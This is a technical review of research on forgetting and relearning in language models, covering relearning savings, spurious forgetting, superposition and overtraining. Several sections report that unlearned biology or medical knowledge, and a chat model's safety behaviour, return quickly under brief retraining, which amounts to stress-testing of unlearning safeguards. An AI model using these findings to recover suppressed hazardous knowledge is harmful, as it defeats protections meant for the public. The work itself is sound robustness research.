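Suppose a model took 2,000 steps to learn chemistry. Fine-tuning on poetry then lowers its score on chemistry questions from 90% to 20%, and 50 steps of training on chemistry restore it. The recovery may be faster than the original learning because the knowledge survived, or because the model has learned a great deal since those first 2,000 steps and can now pick up any subject quickly.

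The right comparison is a second model that is equally capable, also scores 20%, and never learned chemistry:

```
saving = 1 − (steps for the tuned model / steps for the control)
```

If a model regains an ability in 50 steps and the control needs 60, the saving is 17%, and most of the fast return was ordinary learning. If the control needs 1,000 steps, the saving is 95%. In the letter-counting models of Jain and colleagues, the saving was about a third when b was rare in pretraining and 78% to 98% when it was common.

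Three explanations compete, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | Steps compared with the control | Old facts left out of the retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is intact, but the model has lost access to it | Far fewer | Return as well |
| Only traces of the ability survive | Somewhat fewer | Return partly or not at all |
| The model learns the skill afresh | About as many | Do not return |

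The test in the last column is often more conclusive. If we retrain a model on half of the facts it seems to have lost, the other half may come back too. The model can't have relearned those other facts unless it could work them out from the first half.

### Controls that never had the ability

A model that has forgotten a skill rarely behaves exactly like one that never had it. To make the two behave alike, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first pretrained two 100-million-parameter models on natural web text, one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly.

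When both models trained on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it faster at every learning rate. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same twin, learned Korean about as slowly as the twin did. The bilingual model's head start therefore came from its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it. The same happened with multiplication and division, which the researchers taught with synthetic problems.

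One weakness is that the bilingual model had been trained on twice as much text as the comparison model, so part of its head start could come from more exposure to language in general. A control model trained on a different second language would show whether it does.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) included such a control, though in speech recognition models rather than language models. The models had 109 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 hours each of natural recordings in English, French and German. In one experiment, a model learned German for 8,400 updates and then trained only on French. Its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% it reached when the researchers shuffled the audio information.

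A model that had learned German before French relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than a model that had learned English before French. Starting with English therefore saved only about 2% compared with learning only French, so nearly all of the advantage came from the early German.

If the ability had stayed intact, the saving would have been larger than 14%. The model seems to have kept only a sensitivity to speech sounds, mainly in the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio. Swapping these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than swapping later ones. The switch also came early in training, and Plantinga and colleagues never lowered the learning rate after its initial rise. Claim 5 predicts that an old ability will survive poorly under these conditions.

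Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 576 synthetic facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium." One copy of the model learned a given fact, while another was trained on the same name and answer but never together. Both copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts without repeating the old ones.

The model took 3.7 to 4.0 steps to give a fact it had never seen a probability of 90% among eight possible answers. A copy that had learned the fact before needed about 0.69 fewer steps than the matched control, or 18% of the steps needed to learn a new fact. A third copy, which had learned a wrong answer to the same question, was no faster than the control, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the saving.

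However, the model had only partly forgotten the facts. The facts still had a small lead over the control before relearning began, which may account for some of the 0.69 steps. A second measure, which subtracts each copy's starting point, also favoured the learned facts in all three training runs. When Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting, the lead almost disappeared, but only because the model stopped working.

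The savings of 14% and 18% are more consistent with traces of the ability surviving than with the ability remaining intact. However, the model in Zhou's study learned the facts through a few hundred steps of fine-tuning rather than long pretraining.

### Pretraining with and without a subject

To test knowledge from pretraining, researchers have to pretrain the control too. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretraining models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on natural educational web pages. Some models learned medicine in pretraining and were then made to unlearn it with a method that pushes their activations on medical text towards a random direction. For the controls, the researchers filtered medical content out of the pretraining data in one of three ways.

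The researchers then trained every model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as an ordinary model did. The table gives the results at 1.8 billion parameters, with the ratios converted into savings.

| How the control avoided medicine | Tokens it needed, relative to the unlearned model | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining left out whole medical documents | 1.5 times as many | 33% |
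| Medical tokens stayed visible, but the model did not train to predict them | 3 times as many | 67% |
| A placeholder replaced each medical token | 13 times as many | 92% |

The unlearned model began with a much higher loss than the controls, so a better starting point can't explain why it recovered first. Each model also used the learning rate at which it recovered fastest, so a badly chosen rate can't explain the result either. The gap between unlearning and filtering was wider in larger models.

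The size of the saving depends heavily on how little medicine the control already knows. Filtering whole documents leaves medical passages in documents about other things, so that control had learned some medicine. The placeholder control had seen very little medical vocabulary and had to learn the words as well as the facts. The saving due to medical knowledge itself is probably between 33% and 92%. Even the lower figure is well above the savings for the briefly trained language and facts, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

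O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*, which opens by quoting Jain and colleagues' wrapper claim. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of mostly natural web text, with and without documents on biology that could be misused. They tested the models' knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology. Filtering out the documents lowered scores on these questions and left general knowledge intact.

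The filtered models resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on it, more than ten times the resistance of models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed. A capable model can learn an isolated invented fact in four steps, but it takes far longer to learn a field of knowledge, so fresh learning is a poor explanation when a whole field returns at once.

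Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology gave an even clearer result. The suppressed knowledge soon reappeared, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The text could not have taught the biology, so the knowledge must have survived its suppression. This strongly supports claim 1 in a real model.

It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary fine-tuning, because O'Brien and colleagues used a suppression method that deliberately scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject. A model that loses its ability in chemistry while being fine-tuned on poetry has had no such training, and may lose that ability in a different way.

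### Facts that return without being retaught

Deeb and Roger avoided the problem of counting steps. They used unlearning to suppress facts in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts were largely independent: knowing when one organization began does not reveal the founding year of another. They summarized the outcome as

```
recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining
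           / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining
```

For knowledge from pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. The questions had four options, so guessing alone gives 25% accuracy and counts as partial recovery. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, guessing would count as 36% recovery, which is still far below 88%.

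The result was different for invented birthdays, which Llama had learned through fine-tuning on synthetic data. Recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods. A Llama that had never seen the birthdays reached an accuracy of at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, the two methods had removed almost all of that knowledge. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Experiments with invented facts, including Zhou's, may therefore underestimate how well pretrained knowledge persists.

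Deeb and Roger also deliberately built something close to a wrapper. They taught Llama birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays from the same set brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect a change in a real model's later layers that leaves the underlying knowledge intact, at least when the change was made deliberately.

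The test lacks a control model that never learned the facts from pretraining. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public and could serve as this control for biology. If a filtered model learned four fifths of the answers and still failed on the rest, we could rule out that the unlearned Llama had worked out those remaining answers afresh.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a model that learns one task after another. Its main experiment was entirely synthetic. A model starting from random weights learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then learned to answer questions about them. Next it trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

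The researchers then retrained the model on half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained after the first 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained at the end of the second task. They call such a loss *spurious forgetting*, because the model still has the knowledge and has only lost the ability to apply it to the task. This shows that the facts survived, but the retraining covered 50,000 people, so the result is weak evidence about how fast the facts can return.

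The experiment also counts against claim 3. The early training steps did their damage mainly in the lowest layers. When Zheng and colleagues froze those layers during the second task, final accuracy on the first task was 44%, compared with 11% without freezing.

They found similar effects in real models:

- Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight tasks in sequence, including code and mathematics. Its accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and rebounded as it trained on later ones. Freezing the lowest three layers raised its average final score from 47.4 to 53.2.
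- Pythia-410M learned ten sets of new concepts. Freezing its lowest two layers after the first set raised its accuracy on what it had learned from 36% to 42%.
- Llama-2-7B-Chat lost its safety behaviour after a little further tuning and regained it after a similarly small amount.

None of these tests included a control model that had never learned the ability. The rebounds suggest that the earlier abilities survived, since the later tasks did not reteach them, but the eight tasks have overlapping skills, so training on one may improve performance on another. The freezing results are harder to interpret because freezing limits how much a model can change, which would help even if fine-tuning really erased the old skills. A capable chat model could also probably learn to refuse from a few examples even if it had never done so before.

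### How new facts can hide old ones

A run of 150 steps seems too short to erase 100,000 biographies, but Palit and colleagues propose a way that a few steps could hide them all. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a score of 5 for an old question, "Rome" 3 and "Toyota" 2. It then learns many new facts whose answers are all companies. Raising the scores of companies on every question reduces its errors fastest, and this might lift "Toyota" to 7 on the old question. The model now wrongly answers "Toyota", although "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome".

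They tested this in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. For each old fact, they split the change in the model's scores into two parts:

```
change in scores = shared part + part specific to the fact
```

The shared part is the average change over all old facts of the same kind. Subtracting it completely removed the sudden collapse. The slow decline that remained came from the specific part.

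The test on a real model used OLMo 2 1B and 422 facts it had learned from natural pretraining. The model then trained either on invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages, or on real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, it could no longer recall many of the old facts. Recall later recovered as the model continued to learn about the invented people, even though the old facts never reappeared in training, but it kept falling when the model trained on the products.

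Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a name helps the model guess the associated fact. A car's name is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. An invented person's name provides no clue to the employer, so the model has to learn each case separately, and the shift then interferes with that learning. This explanation remains tentative because the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

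They next subtracted the strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts after both kinds of training, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model can't have relearned the facts, because neither the training nor the edit used any old facts. This is the most direct evidence here that knowledge can remain intact in a real model when it seems lost.

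The same result only partly supports claim 2. The harmful change is simple, since one direction per matrix accounts for most of it, but it is spread across the weight matrices of every block.

Palit and colleagues cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, for the finding that a different prompt can restore a lost ability without any edit to the model. On this account, fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt, but the model can still do the old task. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so this recovery can't be relearning either, unless the prompt itself teaches the task.

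### Losses that last

Not all forgetting is a loss of access. OLMo 2 continued to forget facts slowly even after Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from each update. Changes specific to each fact had accumulated, and undoing the shift shared across facts could not reverse them. A model tuned briefly may therefore keep nearly everything, while one tuned much longer on the same data may gradually lose individual facts.

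Researchers can also remove an ability durably on purpose. Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted skill, then trained a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new model behaved the same but relearned the skill much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had it. Because training a new model is expensive, they also tried damaging the old one to a chosen degree:

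```
new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise
```

When α is 0, the model does not change, and as α rises, less of the old model remains. β sets the strength of the noise. The researchers then retrained the damaged model to copy the suppressed one. At the strongest setting, the retrained model resisted relearning as well as a model pretrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. These tests used the Korean and arithmetic models, which are small by current standards.

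Korean therefore returned quickly only when enough of the old weights remained. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights far less, which may be why it so often leaves pretrained abilities easy to recover.

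## Finding the cause of a mismatch: model size and superposition

Claims 1 and 4 hold up reasonably well in real language models, but claim 2 often fails. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored letter counting in a small testbed, while DPO spread its changes over many layers of GPT-2. Two of the possible explanations concern the model itself. Training can spread a change over more components in a larger model, and a model that stores features in overlapping directions may be unable to change one feature without disturbing others.

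### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which difference causes a mismatch, we have to vary it while holding the task, tuning data, training recipe and measure fixed. Comparing a compiled Tracr counter with Goat, the arithmetic-tuned Llama, changes all of these at once. The counter also lacks the normalization layers that rescale a real model's residual stream, and Jain and colleagues had to tune it with a different optimizer than they used for their other models. If the two models give different results, we can conclude that at least one of these differences matters, but we can't tell which.

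Suppose resetting 0.2% of the neurons restores 90% of the old ability in a testbed but only 10% in a real model. If adding only superposition to the testbed lowers the restored share to 50%, superposition can account for half of the 80-point gap. Superposition might have a larger effect when combined with another difference, such as narrower tuning data, so promising pairs of differences are worth testing together.

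Even when two models are trained with the same recipe, the same learning rate can have a larger effect on the wider one. Adam-type optimizers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. Suppose 1,000 weights feed a neuron and each input is 1. If each weight rises by 10⁻⁵, the neuron's total input rises by 0.01. With 4,000 weights, it rises by 0.04. This matters because, according to claim 5, the outcome depends on the learning rate. A fairer comparison would fine-tune each model at several learning rates and compare the runs that learned the new task equally well.

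### Circuits in larger models

The Pythia family suits this design because its models differ in size but were trained on the same natural text. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout pretraining. They used synthetic prompts covering four simple tasks.

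They worked out the steps the 160-million-parameter model used for one of these tasks, completing a sentence with the right name, and checked whether larger models used the same steps. They disabled the attention heads responsible for a step and divided the effect by the effect of disabling everything that could feed the same later components. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The procedure therefore stayed much the same across a 17-fold increase in model size, although the smallest model did not use the heads that detect a repeated name.

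The circuits also tended to be bigger in larger models. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the highest of these is significant. Larger models also have more components overall. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024, so a circuit can gain components and still make up a smaller share of the model.

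Some attention heads changed function during pretraining, without any fine-tuning. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, though the model kept completing the sentences correctly. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable. The base and tuned circuits of a small model may therefore overlap less simply because its circuits shift more, so each model size needs its own estimate of how much circuits change without fine-tuning.

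Tigges and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, and they warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently. Newer work on other tasks only partly agrees with their results. Makou and colleagues also found a shared core of edges in Pythia models of different sizes, but the hint-following circuit looked less concentrated in a larger model. Eight heads reversed 85% of flips in Qwen-2.5-7B and 44% in Qwen-2.5-14B. However, eight heads are 1% of the smaller model's 784 heads and 0.4% of the larger model's 1,920. A test of claim 2 across sizes should compare equal shares of each model's components as well as equal numbers.

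The toxicity results raise a similar problem. Yang and colleagues identified toxic neurons separately in each model, so they may have patched a different share of the neurons in each. The part of DPO's effect that these neurons explain also doesn't clearly fall as models get larger. It was far larger in Mistral-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models have 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so size can't explain the difference, but the number of neurons patched might.

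A cleaner test would train every Pythia model on the same preference pairs and patch the same share of neurons in each. The test would still measure only the total effect of size, because a wider model has more dimensions but may also learn more features, so its superposition could rise or fall.

### Whether larger models need smaller updates

If larger models needed only a simple change to learn a new task, claim 2 might become more accurate with size. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many free parameters fine-tuning needs to come close to its usual result. The standard way to do this is to train a short list of numbers, z, and spread them over the model's weights with a fixed random matrix P:

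```
tuned weights = base weights + P z
```

The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of z that works well enough. It tended to be smaller in larger models.

However, a low-dimensional change is not necessarily localized. Changing a single number in z alters every weight that P connects it to, which can be all of them. Palit and colleagues found that one direction per weight matrix explained most of the forgetting they studied in OLMo 2, but the affected matrices were in every block. The trend is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Aghajanyan and colleagues compared models with different pretraining methods and found that pretraining itself lowers the intrinsic dimension.

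The very small weight change in the largest Tulu-3 model doesn't settle the question either. The model's response to hints hardly changed, so it may have received weaker training rather than needed a smaller update to learn the same thing.

### How superposition spreads the effects of a change

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, begin with an activation vector h that is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

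```
h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d
```

A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set (their dot product is not zero) and a single decoder can recover every feature's strength to within a chosen error. When a model has more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap.

Now suppose fine-tuning moves the activation by an amount s along a unit direction u, and a later component reads a different feature along v. The reading changes by

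```
v · (h + s u) − v · h = s (u · v)
```

In an uncompressed Tracr model, every variable has its own orthogonal subspace, so u · v is 0 and the other reading stays the same. If three features share a plane and are 120 degrees apart, u · v is −0.5 for each pair, and each of the other two readings changes by −0.5s.

The next table applies this to an input where only feature 2 is active, with strength 1. Fine-tuning adds 0.6 along the direction of feature 1.

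| Directions | | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Before | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Orthogonal | After | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| At 120 degrees | Before | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| At 120 degrees | After | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, corrects the original readings at 120 degrees to exactly 0, 1 and 0. After the change, the readings are 0.1, 0.7 and 0. Most of the intended increase in feature 1 is missing, and the reading for feature 2 has fallen by 30%.

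The side effect depends on which other features are active. If the input contains no features, the same change gives readings of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets both errors to zero. Narrow test prompts, which activate few features besides the one that fine-tuning changed, could therefore make the side effects of a change look much smaller than they are on ordinary text.

In a large model, individual overlaps can be tiny and still add up. For d features in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of all squared overlaps, which is an average of at least d/m − 1 per feature. With 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound is 1 per feature. Each overlap could be as small as about 0.011, yet moving an average feature by s would change the other readings by amounts whose squares add up to s², the square of the intended change. Nobody knows how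 many features a real model has, so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

Neurons that respond to several features are not proof of superposition. Suppose two features are stored at right angles, each in its own neuron. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees within the plane of those neurons, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't interfere. Changing one feature now changes both neurons, so if we test for a wrapper by counting changed neurons, a change confined to a single feature may look spread out.

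Second, linear probes can miss information in superposition. Suppose one dimension stores the difference between two features, h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A ReLU decoder recovers both features unless both are active. With p = 0.1, it explains 89% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains only 50%, no matter how small p is. The definition Jain and colleagues use requires a linear readout, so a real model could seem to have lost an ability that its later layers can still use. Anyone testing claim 1 should try a simple nonlinear probe before concluding that the information is gone.

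### Why training may compensate

Interference spreads the effects of a change, but the change could still involve only a few weights. Claim 2 fails only if fine-tuning also alters many components, which it may do to cancel the side effects.

In the three-feature example, suppose the tuning loss requires a reading of 0.6 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. With orthogonal directions, adding 0.6 along feature 1 is enough. At 120 degrees, the model has to add about 1.47 along feature 1 and 0.73 along feature 2:

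```
reading of feature 1 = 1.47 − 0.5 × 1.73 ≈ 0.6
reading of feature 2 = 1.73 − 0.5 × 1.47 ≈ 1.0
```

A change to one feature has become a larger change to two features. With thousands of overlapping features, the corrections could involve much of the network.

In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Wang, the researchers who tried to forecast circuits, develop this idea into a theory of why narrow fine-tuning harms other abilities. They split the gradient into terms that strengthen the features a task needs and terms that reduce interference from all other features. If a task uses 10 of 100,000 features, there are about 10 terms of the first kind and a million of the second. They conclude that most of a fine-tuning update either cancels interference or drifts in directions the data does not constrain.

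However, the calculation counts correction terms without measuring their size, and a million tiny corrections could matter less than 10 large ones. It also assumes an idealized model in which each feature has its own row of weights. To support their theory, Chen and colleagues point to methods that randomly delete 90% to 99% of the weight changes from fine-tuning and scale up the rest. They argue that this removes most of the interference. But the scaling is designed to keep the average change the same, including any part that causes or cancels interference, so the success of these methods is not good evidence for the theory.

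Compensation is also limited, because training corrects only the errors that show up in its data. Fine-tuning on letter counts, for example, does not train the model to repair any damage to its French. We therefore expect broader tuning data, or a KL penalty on ordinary text, to cause more compensating changes and less damage to other abilities. This could be one reason DPO changed so many components of GPT-2.

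The theory also predicts that narrow data can merge features. If two features always occur together in the tuning data and the model is short of dimensions, it can store only their average direction. An input that contains just the first feature then produces half of each, and later layers cannot separate the two. Unlike a wrapper, this would lose information, and a probe should detect the loss. Strings with exactly one more b than a are a natural test case because each count determines the other.

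Merging is still a hypothesis about language models. Chen and colleagues derive it from small networks that reconstruct their inputs, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to predict tokens. They also developed a loss that limits how far activations drift, and it improved both target tasks and general abilities across three model families and 14 tasks. But limiting drift could help no matter what caused the damage, so this result doesn't show that superposition was the cause.

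### Testbeds that come closer to real models

Compressing a Tracr model adds some superposition, and the program it implements is still known. Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The loss penalized both wrong outputs and differences from the original model after each layer. The program that computes the fraction of x's worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14.

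Much of that saving came from dropping information. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model discarded the letters a, b and c, which don't affect the fraction of x's, and mostly kept separate directions for the variables it needed. It stored other variables, such as each token's position, in overlapping directions. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor measure of superposition, so the overlaps have to be measured directly.

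This could also mislead anyone who repeats the letter-counting experiment. A compressed model that counts only a's may no longer distinguish b from c. Fine-tuning it to count b's would then have to restore that distinction, and the extra changes would look like an effect of superposition.

InterpBench addresses a different weakness with 86 models that have known circuits but get their weights from ordinary gradient descent. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs and one is for name completion. During training, Gupta and colleagues repeatedly copy a component's activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the component belongs to the circuit, the network must give the same answer as the known program does after the equivalent swap. Otherwise, the copying must not change the network's answer. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of a normally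 trained transformer.

However, each InterpBench model performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues think this involves too few features to show superposition. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages does not affect the model's output, but replacing some of them with zeros does. Pruning neurons by setting their weights to zero, as Jain and colleagues did, could therefore change the output even if those neurons play no role in the task.

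Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, trained several known circuits to share one MLP. They hoped that its neurons would serve several tasks but did not have time to check. Even if the neurons do serve several tasks, the features could still be orthogonal, as in the rotated example.

### An experiment to isolate superposition

No published study appears to have tested the wrapper account by fine-tuning compressed Tracr models or InterpBench models. Jain and colleagues do not describe compressing their compiled models, so their Tracr results come from models with almost no superposition.

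Changing only the width of a compressed model can't show whether size or superposition causes a mismatch, because a narrower model also has less capacity. Research on adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors, offers a better design. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) fixes the width of a small classifier and varies the number of features. The classifier becomes less resistant to attack as the number of features per dimension rises. A second experiment keeps one class's direction orthogonal to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then don't alter that class's features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) instead keeps the number of features the same and changes how often each is active.

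For the wrapper account, the experiment could work as follows, with all data synthetic:

1. Compile a program that counts a's and uses the other letters for something else, such as reporting which letter comes first. Compression then has to keep them.
2. Compress it twice to the same width. In one version, penalize any overlap between the count of a's and the other features. In the other, allow the overlap.
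3. Check that both versions still follow the program, by comparing their accuracy and the output of each layer with the original. Discard any pair that differs on these measures, since compression can change how a model encodes a variable.
4. Fine-tune both to count b on strings with exactly one more b than a. Use several learning rates, and compare runs that reach the same accuracy.
5. Find the smallest set of weights that restores the counting of a's when we reset them to their values before fine-tuning. Compare it with random sets of the same size.
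6. Test the program's other functions for damage, and repeat everything with examples of those functions mixed into the tuning data.

Resetting the weights is better than setting them to zero because it directly tests whether undoing a small part of fine-tuning restores the old ability. The orthogonal version controls for any changes that compression itself causes.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
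| A few weights are enough in both versions, and other functions still work | Overlap does not spread the change at this scale, which makes the other differences more likely causes |
| A few weights are enough in both, but other functions suffer more with overlap | Superposition spreads the effects of a local change, and training does not compensate |
| A few weights are enough without overlap, but many are needed with it | Superposition alone can make claim 2 fail |
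| The third result appears only with mixed tuning data | Training compensates for interference when the data reveals it |
| Many weights are needed in both | Something else about compressed models spreads the change |

The third or fourth result would show that superposition can cause the mismatch, but we can't use a program with a dozen variables to measure how much of the mismatch in Llama superposition explains. The next step would be to repeat the experiment in trained networks with many known circuits, increasing the number of features while keeping the width fixed. If the number of weights needed rises steadily as the features overlap more, superposition becomes a much more plausible explanation for the mismatch in real models too.

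## Finding the cause of a mismatch: data, training length and objective

A testbed and a real language model also have different training histories, so a claim could hold in one and fail in the other even if both had the same size and amount of superposition.

### Breadth of pretraining data

The finding that 5 to 15 neurons carry the change came from models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and had little to build on except the a-counter. Web-trained models are probably rarely in that position, because they have so many abilities that at least one is likely to help with a new task.

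Suppose each old ability has a 1% chance of being useful for a new task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is useful is then

```
with 5 abilities:     1 − 0.99^5   ≈  5%
with 500 abilities:   1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%
```

The numbers are invented and real abilities are not independent, but the difference is large enough that the testbed's low-frequency condition may be rare in practice.

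The frequencies don't transfer to real models either. The lowest frequency tested for b was 0.1%. At that frequency, a skill would account for 5.9 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data, more than the story model's entire pretraining used.

Claim 1 should be easier to satisfy in a broad model, which has more abilities worth reusing, but claim 2 could be harder. If a new task can draw on parts of 20 old abilities, fine-tuning may strengthen each of them slightly instead of concentrating the change in a small set of components. A broad model also has more shortcuts, so some of what it reuses will be only weakly relevant.

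The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-2's number features made addition much easier to learn, and Pythia improved greatly even on two-step sums that it had almost never solved. The studies that filtered medicine or biology out of pretraining come closest to varying the breadth of pretraining, but they removed one subject and measured how fast the model learned it, not which components changed. Chen and colleagues found that circuits change less when a model already does a task well, but they compared different tasks in one model, so differences in task difficulty may explain the result.

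To isolate the effect of breadth, we could pretrain three grammar-trained models for the same number of steps, with the same number of exercises in counting a's and counting b's. The rest of the data would come from 5, 50 or 500 other tasks, depending on the model. After fine-tuning all three in the same way, we would find the smallest set of weights we could reset to restore each model's ability to count a's. If that set grows with the number of tasks, breadth spreads the fine-tuning change across more weights. More tasks also mean more features, so we would need to repeat the experiment in wider models to separate the effect of breadth from that of superposition.

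### Length of pretraining

In the testbed, the ability to count a's survived fine-tuning better after 200,000 steps of pretraining than after 50,000, but in some real models, abilities survive fine-tuning less well after longer pretraining.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining on natural text. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Its scores matched those of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

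They saw no such effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that larger models are immune, because those models had seen far less text for their size:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Story model of Jain and colleagues, 91 million parameters | 3.9 billion | 43 |
| OLMo, 7 billion, no effect seen | 3 trillion | about 430 |
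| Olmo 3, 7 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | about 840 |
| OLMo-1B, where the decline begins | 2.5 trillion | about 2,500 |

If tokens per parameter are what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, to reach the same point. The story model is far below that point.

To find the reason, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text like their pretraining data. The damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining, as did the damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to these changes grew, but beyond a certain point sensitivity grew faster, and more pretraining made the final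 model worse.

They also proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. When the network has learned its nth feature, of strength σ_n, its loss under noise changes by

```
change in loss ≥ (2 d γ² − σ_n) σ_n
```

Here d is the number of dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 therefore raises the noisy network's loss by at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, even though it improves the network without noise. Noise can damage each new feature, and for the weak features learned late, this damage outweighs the benefit.

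The testbed and OLMo-1B may be at different stages of pretraining. After 50,000 steps, the letter-counting model still lacked a reliable b-counter, so more pretraining gave it a more relevant ability. OLMo-1B had learned its main abilities long before 2.3 trillion tokens, and further training mostly made them more fragile.

### Tokens or learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a later checkpoint has both more tokens and a lower rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the lower rate causes much of the harm. Their explanation uses *sharpness*, how steeply the loss rises when the weights move a little. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η. Lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this ceiling from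 200 to 2,000. There is evidence that language models follow the same rule, but nobody has proved it.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the decay that followed. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped when the decay began. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

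Springer and colleagues' small models were more sensitive when trained for longer. All of them ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in final rates can't explain this. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also takes more steps at low rates, so these models don't show whether the added sensitivity comes from those steps or from training length itself.

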